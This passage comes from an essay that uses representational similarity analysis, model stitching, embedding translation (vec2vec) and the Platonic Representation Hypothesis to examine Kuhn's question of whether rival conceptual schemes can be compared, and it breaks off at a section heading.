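Laakso and Cottrell turned this idea into a measurement. They list the distances between all pairs of points in each network and calculate the correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if multiplying every number in one list by the same positive amount, and perhaps adding a constant, gives the other list. For example, the distances 3, 4 and 5 have a correlation of 1 with 6, 8 and 10. A correlation of 0 means that the lists have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls linearly as the other rises. Moving, rotating or reflecting all the points in a network together changes none of its distances, and enlarging the whole arrangement leaves the correlation the same.

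Correlation is slightly too loose a test, however, because it also ignores an added constant. Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that two arrangements have the same shape. For example, the distances 13, 14 and 15 correlate perfectly with 3, 4 and 5, but the first three form a nearly equilateral triangle and the last three form a right triangle.

The method also depends on knowing beforehand which point belongs to which bird. There are six ways to pair the three points in one network with the three in the other. The right pairing gives a correlation of 1, but two of the others give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. Laakso and Cottrell assume we can label each point by the input that produced it, which is easy if both networks receive the same photographs.

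Without labels, we could look for the pairing with the highest correlation, and there are methods for matching networks without paired inputs. But the best match may pair points that differ in meaning. A network trained on vehicles might place cars, vans and buses at distances of 6, 8 and 10. It would match the first bird network perfectly, but we would not conclude that its point for cars represented swans.

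For language models, even the labels are open to dispute. If we pair the points for "planet" in an old model and a modern one, we do so because the word is spelled the same in both. Kuhn and his critics disagree about whether it is the same word in any deeper sense.

### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on small networks that learned to name colours. They had 627 colour samples and, for each one, readings of the light at different wavelengths. The networks had to classify every sample as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Laakso and Cottrell presented the samples in four different formats, which they compared to the senses of different species:

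- The "real" format gave the network 12 readings, each as a number between 0 and 1.
- The binary format gave the same readings in binary digits, which required 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian format spread each reading over five inputs, so that nearby values produced overlapping patterns.
- The sequential format left out the light altogether. It numbered the samples from 1 to 627 and gave the network the three digits. These still carried some information, because the samples were in order of colour.

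They trained five networks on each format, starting from different random weights. Each network had three neurons in its hidden layer, the layer between the input and the output. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden activation vectors of every pair of samples. The 627 samples form 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 pairs, so each list of distances they correlated had that many entries.

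Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same format. They were still above 0.8 between networks that used different formats from among real, binary and Gaussian, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential format. Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs. Before any training, the distances between samples in the real and Gaussian formats had a correlation of nearly 1. The binary format is a better test because its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6.

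In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten and used only the sequential format and a longer version of the real format. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each format. The hidden distances correlated much less with the input distances, at about 0.23 for the real format and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. This is good evidence that networks can arrange the same samples similarly even when they have different numbers of neurons.

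The results across formats were much weaker this time, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between networks trained on the real format and networks trained on the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time, but they don't report training any for longer to check. They conclude that individuals with different sense organs may represent the world in similar ways. That is fair if it means that this sometimes happens, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it in general.

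All the networks also learned the same five colour names, which could produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose two networks each put all the samples of a colour at a single point, and the distance between any two colours is either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random separately in each network. If the colours are equally common, about a fifth of all pairs have distance zero. The gap between these pairs and the rest contributes about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the variance that the two lists of distances share, and the random differences add about 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 to the variance of each list. The correlation would then be about 0.16/0.192, or 0.83, even though the networks had only the grouping of samples by name in common. So a correlation above 0.8 is little evidence of whether both networks place purple closer to red than to green.

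Neuroscientists now use much the same method to compare brains with computer models. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) sets it out for cases where researchers don't know which unit in a model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of brain. Researchers calculate how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ and enter the results in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. They can then compare a brain region's table with a model's. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) notes that this table leaves out the roles of individual neurons. There are now many rival measures, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* complains, but this one already raises most of the philosophical difficulties.

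Two systems can have similar tables and still work differently, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from such similarities. Suppose that in every photograph the swans are on water, the geese on grass and the ducks in reeds. A network that sorts birds and one that sorts backgrounds could then have very similar tables. Photographs of swans on grass would reveal the difference, but a researcher would think to include them only if they already suspected that the networks differed.

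### Neurons and meanings

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the wrong question. The dimensions of Churchland's face space are properties such as nose width, but the dimensions of a network's layer are neurons. Fodor and Lepore had asked how two people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, whereas Laakso and Cottrell showed how two creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore compare this to explaining how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland would need an argument that states with matching positions also have matching contents, and they say he never gave one.

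They also describe a case in which the match fails. One person's concept of a rock depends on only three dimensions: hardness, darkness and weight. Another person puts rocks in the same place on all three, but also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet it seems wrong to say the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

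This is a good objection to the view that sharing part of a space is enough. Churchland came close to that view when he argued that two figures of the same shape are comparable even if one lies in a space with more dimensions. The objection is less damaging to Laakso and Cottrell, who compare distances in the whole space. In the second person's space, rocks are closer to animals and further from bricks than in the first person's. If we measured the distances between rocks, bricks, turtles and dogs, the correlation would fall, as it should.

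The correlation would also fall if the second person had merely learned more facts, so the problem of collateral information remains. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's results can't solve it, since two individuals may have unrelated histories. The design of the colour experiment supports him. Its networks differed in their senses and size, but they all learned the same names for the same samples and nothing else about colour. A more relevant experiment would train one network only to name colours, and another to name them and also classify each sample as paint or cloth, to test how far the additional knowledge moved the colours.

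A high correlation can also be misleading, as the two imaginary astronomy models show. The sun–Mars, sun–earth and Mars–earth distances are about 1, 5 and 5.7 in the older model, and 5.7, 5 and 1 in the modern one. The two lists have a correlation of about −0.7, which seems right for models that group the three bodies differently.

If we add 97 other words, such as "month" and "telescope", and both models put them in exactly the same places, there are 4,950 distances between the hundred words. Only 196 of these could differ, because only the sun and the earth have moved. The overall correlation would usually stay high, even though a local mismatch like this is just what Kuhn had in mind. Researchers looking for such a mismatch would do better to compare the models one word at a time, by correlating each word's distances to all the other words. They could then find the words that had moved,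 though they would still have to work out whether the cause was a new kind or only a new fact.

Fodor and Lepore also think that similarity of meaning would be of little use even if we could measure it. A theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. If he is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but the sentence is still false. Similarity doesn't support ordinary explanations of what people do either. Someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with even a close imitation. Things are always similar in some respect, and which respect may matter a great deal.

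If they are right, state-space semantics has a serious problem as a general theory of meaning. But comparing taxonomies doesn't require two words to mean exactly the same thing, because Kuhn required only that the kinds have the same structure. The point about respects still applies, because an overall correlation combines them all. Two networks might represent the colour and size of birds in the same way but group the birds into species differently.

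### What is a cluster about?

Calvo Garzón has another objection, which holds even if two structures match perfectly. His thesis defends Quine's view that no objective fact determines what the words of a language refer to. He argues that Churchland's kind of similarity allows more than one translation between the same two networks. In a simple case, the goose and the duck are both at distance 5 from the swan, so we can swap them without changing any distance.

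Labelling the points by their inputs removes that ambiguity but not the one that interested Quine. Every photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of rabbit parts attached to each other. If two networks both have a cluster for these photographs, we can translate the first cluster as "rabbit" and the second as "attached rabbit parts", and neither the distances nor the labels will show that we have made a mistake.

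The best reply starts from the other half of Churchland's account, the causal relations between a network and its surroundings. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) develops a version of this for networks trained to classify things. On Shea's view, clusters of activation vectors have content and single neurons don't need any, so he doesn't have to say what each dimension means. A cluster represents a property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's outputs. For example, NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had separate clusters for vowels and consonants in its hidden layer. A cluster can also misrepresent, because a new sample may land in it without having the property.

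If Shea is right, two networks of different sizes can share a concept. Suppose two of the colour networks each have a cluster for the red samples, and the cluster contributes to the output "red" in both. Both clusters then represent redness, or some property closely connected with it, even though one network has three hidden neurons and the other has ten.

Fodor and Lepore anticipated a reply of this kind. If causal relations to red things are enough to give a dimension its content, they ask, why shouldn't causal relations to dogs do the same for the concept *dog*? The concept's position among other concepts would then have nothing to do with what it is about. They seem right that Churchland can't explain content by relative position alone. But he can accept causal relations as part of the explanation and still use positions to describe how a network sorts the things it responds to, which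 is what matters most for Kuhn's question.

Shea's account also relies on people, because on his view a network's outputs get their content from how the people who trained it interpret them. The output "red" in the colour networks means red because Laakso and Cottrell used it to mean red. Shea must also explain why the cluster for red samples doesn't represent the property of being either red, blue, green or yellow, which all red samples share. He excludes that property by counting only natural ones, roughly those that could figure in a law of nature or a similar explanation. This restriction helps rule out some of Quine's strange translations too, though perhaps not "attached rabbit parts".

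The restriction is reasonable, but scientists in different periods have disagreed about which properties are natural in this sense. Mars, Venus and Jupiter all wander against the fixed stars, and they all circle the sun. A Ptolemaic astronomer would have chosen wandering as the property that explains the others, while a Copernican would choose circling the sun. Researchers who tested the older and the modern astronomy models on only these three planets and some stars might find that the distances matched perfectly. They could conclude that both models organise those bodies in the same way, but they could not tell whether either model's cluster represented bodies that wander or bodies that circle the sun.

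## Can one network's representations be translated into another's?

Comparing distances shows whether two networks arrange the same items similarly, but not whether one network could use the other's arrangement. To test that, researchers learn a translation map, a function that turns one network's activation vectors into the other's, and then run the second network on the translated vectors. A successful map doesn't by itself show that the networks have the same concepts in different coordinates and are therefore commensurable, because a map can also work very well between networks that have almost nothing in common.

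### Joining two networks

Model stitching is the most direct test of this kind. Suppose networks A and B both classify photographs of birds. Researchers choose a layer, keep A's layers up to that point and B's layers after it, and freeze the weights in both parts. They then train a small map, called the stitch, to turn A's activation vector for each photograph into an input for B's layers, which produce a label.

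The stitching penalty is the amount by which the joined network does worse than B alone:

penalty = minₛ L(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − L(B)

Here L is the loss, s is a stitch from some permitted family, such as all linear maps, and ∘ means that each function takes the output of the one to its right. We take the minimum to use the best stitch in the family. If the loss is the error rate, and B gets 5% of the photographs wrong while the best joined network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

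*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) traces stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) and a later version by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021). In the later version, the stitch is a simple linear map, so it can do little to solve the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues argued that two networks with the same design but very different internal representations could not be stitched. If that were true, a penalty near zero would be good evidence that A and B represent the same things.

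Hernandez and colleagues soon gave a reason for doubt. They reported in *Model Stitching* (2022) that they could get high accuracy by feeding the output of late layers in one small network into much earlier layers of another. Those earlier layers normally receive barely processed images, so it is odd that they could work with almost fully processed ones.

Smith and colleagues then tested networks they knew to be different. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a separate colour for each digit, so every 0 was on red. They trained one network to classify by shape and another by colour. When they stitched the colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, whichever layer they chose, so the penalty was below zero even though the two networks relied on different information.

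To rule out the possibility that the colour network's early layers still carried some information about shape, the researchers trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it to one that had learned only from grey digits. They trained the stitch on colour patches too, so that the joined network had to classify red as 0, for example. It classified every patch correctly, compared with 99% accuracy for the digit network on its own task. Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network with ten random points, one for each digit, surrounded by random noise. The same method gave 100% accuracy in the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but failed in the two earliest positions.

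These further experiments suggest why stitching is so easy, though they don't directly refute Bansal and colleagues, because the stitch learned a different task from the one B had learned, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The stitch only has to learn a code, such as "red means 0", and for this it needs only well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when the researchers spread the noise more widely, so that the clusters overlapped. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that each 7 came out as an 8, which wouldn't count as a translation of "seven".

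A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues stitched a standard ImageNet network, which scored 76% alone, to a network trained on pictures restyled so that texture was no help in classifying them. The stitched network scored at most 49%. This could mean that the two networks represent different things, but the one trained on restyled pictures was also worse at its own task, and a longer search might have found a better stitch.

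Part of the problem is deciding whether to train the stitch to match the correct label, B's own output, or the activation vector B would have had at that layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching labels or outputs can be too loose a test, while matching vectors can be too strict because it penalises differences that B's later layers would have ignored. It proposes training the joined network to match B's activations from the stitch up to the layer before the output.

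A later version of *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes Smith's results to ordinary stitching, which does not account for invariances, the changes in the input that a network ignores. A network that classifies by shape should give the same answer when the background changes colour. In the coloured-digits case, we could test this by showing the joined network a 7 on a red background. If it outputs 0, it is still relying on colour.

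### Describing items by landmarks

Relative representations avoid training a stitch at all. Moschella and colleagues proposed them in 2022, and Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gives the formula. Researchers choose some items a₁ to aₖ as anchors and describe any other item z by its similarity to each of them:

r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(aₖ))]

E(z) is the network's embedding of z, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose one network puts "dog" at (1, 0), "oak" at (0, 1) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6). With "dog" and "oak" as anchors, the relative representation of "cat" is the list of its cosines with them, (0.8, 0.6). Suppose a second network's embeddings are the same but rotated by 90 degrees, so that "dog" is at (0, 1), "oak" at (−1, 0) and "cat" at (−0.6, 0.8). The coordinates are all different, but the cosines are still 0.8 and 0.6. If a network's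 late layers were trained on these lists of similarities, researchers can attach them to another network's early layers without further training.

This is close to Churchland's revised view that a concept depends on its position relative to others. Because the method needs no training, it also can't learn a code like "red means 0". If the two astronomy models used "star" and "Mars" as anchors, "sun" would have a different description in each, revealing their disagreement. But somebody has to choose anchors that mean the same in both networks, so "planet" would be a bad choice. If Kuhn is right that rival taxonomies agree about most things, there should be plenty of better ones.

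Anchors also have to be fairly close to the item. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured distances between texts in embeddings from Mistral and OpenAI. The two models' distances were strongly correlated for texts close together, at above 0.8 in one collection, but the correlation was near zero for texts far apart. They calculated the correlations separately within narrow bands of distance, so the models may well agree that two texts are far apart and disagree only about how far. Even so, the distance from "swan" to a remote anchor such as "mortgage" is a poor guide to where "swan" belongs.

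Chen and colleagues therefore use many small sets of anchors and add new ones as they find confident matches. Starting from 15 known pairs, they recovered over 90% of the matching texts in one collection. This fits Kuhn's picture of a learner who starts from common ground and works outwards, but Kuhn was interested in what happens when the learner reaches a word with no match.

### Translating without paired texts

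Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, use no known pairs. Their method, vec2vec, translates between embedding models, which are networks that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They gave vec2vec a million embeddings from each of two models, using different passages for each model, and did not identify the passages.

vec2vec carries the embeddings from both models into a shared space and out again into either model's own space. Its training makes four demands:

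- A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator improves when this network fails. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
- So should an embedding that goes to the other model and back.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

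None of these requires a paired example. To score the result, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the target model belonged to the same passage. Here are some of their scores, with those for leaving the vectors untranslated in the last column:

| Translation | General texts | Medical records | General texts, untranslated |
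|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| GTR to Stella | 99% | 27% | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 1% | 0% |

GTE and Stella both descend from the language model BERT, and their embeddings already matched before any translation, so the perfect score in the first row means little. Models with different ancestors provide a better test. Their untranslated vectors never matched, while translated ones matched between 82% and 100% of the time on general texts, even though the method was trained without pairs of vectors for the same text.

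The method does worse on texts less like those it was trained on, such as the medical records. Some of this may be because the records resemble one another. Even without translation, accuracy between the related models Stella and E5 fell from 99% on general texts to 59% on the records. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, was also weaker. Translation from Granite to CLIP succeeded 35% of the time, and from GTE to CLIP almost never.

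Training is also unreliable. From 15 random starts, vec2vec reached 80% accuracy 14 times for a pair of related models but only 3 times for an unrelated pair, and the main scores come from the best of several runs. This makes vec2vec less dependable as a tool, but one successful run is enough to show that a good map exists.

Dar found a simpler way to look for the map. He groups each model's embeddings into clusters and matches the clusters by comparing the two models' tables of similarities. Using the matched clusters as anchors, he pairs each embedding with the average of its likely neighbours in the other model, fits a rotation to these rough pairs, and repeats the process to improve the fit. With 60,000 texts instead of two million, he got at least 96% right for all twenty translations he tried, compared with vec2vec's published low of 82%. The method still occasionally settled on a worse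 map for one pair of models.

The earlier worry was that, without labels, the best match might pair a car with a swan. Dar's result suggests that this is much less of a danger with thousands of passages, because their similarities form a pattern that fits in only one way. However, both sets of passages came from the same collection. The researchers didn't identify matching passages, but they did ensure that both models were given text about the same sorts of things.

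*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends the approach to people, reporting that rotations found without paired examples can translate between embeddings of brain activity from different people looking at photographs. In an informal company test described in DEJAN's *Live Blog*, however, translation from Google's Gemini embeddings to a smaller open model's was highly accurate, but the reverse direction failed completely. A single informal test is weak evidence, and the smaller embeddings may simply have lacked information needed to produce the larger ones.

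### Why a map can succeed cheaply

A map that fits its training examples perfectly may show nothing about the networks. If n activation vectors x₁ to xₙ from network A are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some linear map sends each xᵢ exactly to yᵢ, whatever target vectors y₁ to yₙ are chosen in network B.

A linear map can send linearly independent vectors x₁, …, xₙ to any targets y₁, …, yₙ. Each weighted sum of the x's has only one set of weights, so we can define the map to send c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ to c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ, and to send anything perpendicular to all the x's to zero. A layer of 4,000 neurons can have independent vectors for 4,000 words, and a linear map would then fit every word exactly even if we shuffled the targets so that "planet" had to map to "teapot".

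The imaginary astronomy models have only two neurons per layer, so a linear map can fit two words. The older model has the sun at (4, 1) and the earth at (1, 5), and the modern one has them the other way round. One linear map carries both words exactly to their modern positions. Mars is at (5, 1) in both models. Its old vector is 24/19 times the sun's minus 1/19 times the earth's, so the map sends it to 24/19 × (1, 5) − 1/19 × (4, 1), or about (1.1, 6.3). This is close to the modern sun and far from the modern Mars, so the map has kept the old grouping of Mars with the sun.

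Jha and Dar both control for this by testing their maps on items left out of training. Their maps also had no pairs to memorise, so memorising pairs can't explain their success. But testing on new items isn't always enough. Smith's stitches worked on new images because every new red patch resembled the old ones. A harder test leaves out a whole kind. If we trained the stitch on nine colours, there would be no reason for it to map the tenth to the remaining digit. But a stitch trained on nine digits has some chance of placing the tenth correctly if A and B really sort digits alike. This test is much like Kuhn's condition that kinds should project to new cases.

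Researchers can also limit the kind of map they allow. Yao and colleagues distinguish three families by what they leave unchanged. An isometry, such as a rotation, keeps all distances. A similarity may also enlarge or shrink the whole space, but it keeps angles. An affine map may stretch the space in one direction and not another, so it can change both distances and angles, but it keeps straight lines straight. Stretching can change which items are nearest neighbours, so the success of an affine map doesn't show that two networks group things alike. No rotation can map one of the two astronomy models onto the other, because the sun is close to Mars in one and far from it in the other.

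As another control, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to measure how much unwanted learning the stitch does by itself. A random network still passes on much of the information in the picture, so the joined network may do fairly well on easy tasks. The relevant measure is how much better a trained network does than this baseline. Smith and colleagues also stitched a network to itself. A stitch that only translated would have left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy rose, so the stitch was doing some of the classifying.

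Finally, a test of translation should check whether the translated vectors work for a task such as matching passages, as well as how close they are to the correct vectors. Jha and colleagues compared their method, vec2vec, with other methods. In translating from GTR to GTE, one of the others produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.85 to the correct ones but matched almost no passages correctly. vec2vec's cosine was only slightly higher, at 0.87, but it matched 93%. Dar gives a likely reason: all the embeddings in a model share a large common component, so even the wrong vectors point in roughly the same direction.

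*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) found something similar for a model that turns satellite observations into embeddings. A map from one version of the model to the next had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 but picked out the right item only 28% of the time. In a separate test, a classifier built for the new version was less accurate when it used the output of the map with the higher cosine similarity. More generally, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that geometric measures can miss changes that strongly affect a network's predictions and be sensitive to changes that don't.

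*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of whether one network can use another's representations. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Li and colleagues joined layers from different world models and tested whether the result could still plan actions that reached a goal. They report only a limited loss in performance for several pairs of good models. Planning requires more than ten well-separated clusters, so a code like "red means 0" is a less likely explanation of this result. However, they connected the layers with small neural networks, which can do more of the computation themselves than linear maps can.

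### Translator or bilingual?

Stitching seems to fit Kuhn's description of translation, because B's weights stay fixed, as a translator's existing language does. But an existing language has a limited stock of words, while B's representation space includes vectors that B never produces for any input. A map could send the old word "planet" to one of these vectors, somewhere between the modern planets and the sun, which would be more like adding a word to B's language than translating into it. Researchers can check for this by comparing translated vectors with the ones B produces itself. vec2vec includes such a check in its training, which penalises translated embeddings that a second network can distinguish from real ones.

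A map between two networks might instead resemble a third person who has learned both languages. vec2vec is trained on embeddings of a million passages from each model, and it learns a shared space that belongs to neither. Kuhn's bilingual historian can explain both Ptolemy and Copernicus, but that doesn't show that either astronomer could have translated the other. If a large map is needed to connect two networks, the information needed for translation may be in the map and missing from the networks.

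A rotation applies one rule to every vector, as when we convert miles to kilometres, so it can't include a special entry for "planet". Dar's success with maps that are nearly rotations is therefore more informative than vec2vec's success with a more flexible map. The models in his experiment seem to differ mostly in their coordinates, at least for matching passages.

Matching passages is only weak evidence that two models group things the same way, though. To pick out a passage about Mars from among 8,192 others, a map only needs to preserve its topic and some details. It could do this even if one model grouped Mars with the sun and the other grouped it with the earth. The models in these experiments also learned largely from modern texts, so we should expect them to share most of their kinds, somewhat as two modern textbooks would.

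A shared space also doesn't amount to a shared taxonomy. Suppose vec2vec placed embeddings from the old and the modern astronomy models in one space, with every body in the right place. The Ptolemaic and Copernican categories of planet would still overlap without either containing the other, so they couldn't both belong to a single taxonomy, even though both could have positions in that space.

In Davidson's Saturnian example, translating in stages is a problem because we couldn't check the Saturnians' work. With networks, we can compare the indirect route with a direct one. In the TESSERA experiment, translating version 1 into version 2 through an intermediate version gave an average squared error of about 0.087, compared with 0.058 for a direct map. So a chain of acceptable translations may produce a poor one, and translatability through a third network is a weaker condition than direct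 translatability.

### Which errors count as failed translation?

Two networks with the same design and training examples will still differ if they start from different random weights, so a map between them will have some error. That error is a reasonable estimate of noise. We would expect noise to be spread over many unrelated items, to fall on different items when we retrain the map, and to shrink as we add training examples.

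A failure of the kind Kuhn described should instead be concentrated in a few connected words and recur in every run, however much data we use to fit the map. In the earlier example of astronomy models with a hundred words, we can translate 98 words perfectly by leaving their vectors unchanged. The other two, "sun" and "earth", are each off by a distance of 5, so the average error is 0.1. Anyone who looked only at the average would probably attribute the error to noise.

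A concentrated error may come from a new kind or only from a new fact, and checking how the rest of the kind translates can help tell which. If the seven Ptolemaic planets map to three modern groups, with the sun among the stars, the moon among the satellites and the other five among the planets, the old kind has been split up. The old word "planet" then has no good translation.

Concentrated errors can also come from missing information. An older model trained on no text about telescopes has nothing to match a modern model's vector for "telescope", although the modern model may be able to represent everything the older one does. Translation should then fail in only one direction, whereas a clash between kinds should cause errors in both, because the kinds partly overlap and neither contains the other. Translation from CLIP to Granite succeeded 72% of the time, about twice as often as the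 reverse. That looks more like a difference in how much detail the two models record than a clash between their kinds, though Jha and colleagues did not test for either.

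## How far do separately trained networks come to agree?

A good translation map shows that two networks can be matched, but not whether networks in general become more alike as they improve. If they do, we might find rival schemes only among networks that perform poorly, and those schemes would gradually disappear with better training.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are growing more alike. They hypothesize that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network should recover the pattern of events that produced both. They compare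 this with convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth, which Kuhn opposed.

Huh and colleagues drew part of their evidence for convergence from 78 image networks, which they grouped by performance on a set of standard tasks. The networks that could do more of the tasks arranged a collection of photographs more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. The researchers then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled an image network's arrangement of the pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence may have limits, since some inputs lack information that others contain. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

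### Two ways to score agreement

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network's representation space, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all n items:

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

Here Nᴬ(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in network A. When A takes pictures and B takes text, an item is a picture together with its caption. Suppose the three pictures nearest to a swan picture show a goose, a duck and a lake, and the three captions nearest to the swan's caption belong to the goose picture, the duck picture and a picture of a ballet. Two of the three neighbours match, so the swan item scores 2/3. With n items, two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

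Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the pairs of items at once, as the comparison of distance lists did for the colour networks. We first make a table K of the dot products between all the items' activation vectors in network A, and a table L for network B. We then centre each table, which has the same effect as moving all of a network's points together until their average is at the origin. Writing K̄ and L̄ for the centred tables, the score is

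CKA(K, L) = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over every entry in the table. CKA is 1 if one centred table is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. Researchers call it a global measure because distant pairs count as well as close ones, whereas neighbour overlap is local.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can get higher scores without being more alike. One cause is width, the number of neurons in the layers being compared. Suppose two networks each give 1,024 items random vectors, in layers with far more than 1,024 neurons. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables every item has a large dot product with itself and a relatively tiny one with every other item. The two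 tables look alike and CKA is close to 1, even though the two networks' vectors are unrelated. The paper shows that CKA's chance level grows with the ratio of the width to the number of items. In the Wikipedia comparison, that ratio ranged from about 0.2 to 8. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the width.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper networks by chance alone.

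Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by null calibration. They keep the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that most pictures now have the wrong caption, and compute the score again. A few hundred shuffles show what scores arise by chance. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score s to

calibrated score = max((s − t)/(1 − t), 0)

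For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2. Scores at or below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score remains 1. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and again take the highest score, so the threshold accounts for choosing the highest of many scores.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of points can be fitted onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby items showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks seemed to have the same neighbours but not the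 same distances between them.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend, so they are right to claim only that they found little evidence of global convergence.

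### How many neighbours do the networks share?

Overlap between networks can rise steadily with capability and still be low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the image network DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Their overlap was 0.135, about fourteen times the chance level, but they still shared an average of only 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

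When Koepke and colleagues drew the neighbours from a collection of 15 million items, the overlap between image networks and language models fell to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the scoring method alone does not explain the fall. In a small collection, two networks may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a collection with many cars, an image network's nearest neighbour for a car may be one photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make.

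When the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image networks and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to between 100 and 250 words. Agreement was still well below the level that two image networks reach, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation.

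It is less clear that the disagreement lies mainly inside the categories. Koepke and colleagues used a collection of labelled photographs to compare how networks ranked the distances between items. Agreement between an image network and a language model was 77–85% of that between two image networks for pairs in the same class, but only 51–58% for all pairs together.

The upward trend may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models with image networks from the DINOv2 family. When they measured the language models' strength by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the stronger recent models did not continue the earlier rise in agreement with the image networks. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by how well the models predict text. The choice of DINOv2 networks may itself have limited the agreement.

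Agreement also depends on a network's design. In their study of world models, Li and colleagues chose a network that received its images through DINOv2 as a reference, and measured other networks' neighbour overlap with it at several points during training. Networks that received their images through other transformers, the design behind most language models, generally became more like the reference. One that used ResNet, an older design, remained different. It was also the worst planner in four of the five test environments, so it may differ partly because it is a weaker network, rather than because it has another good way of representing the scenes.

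### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

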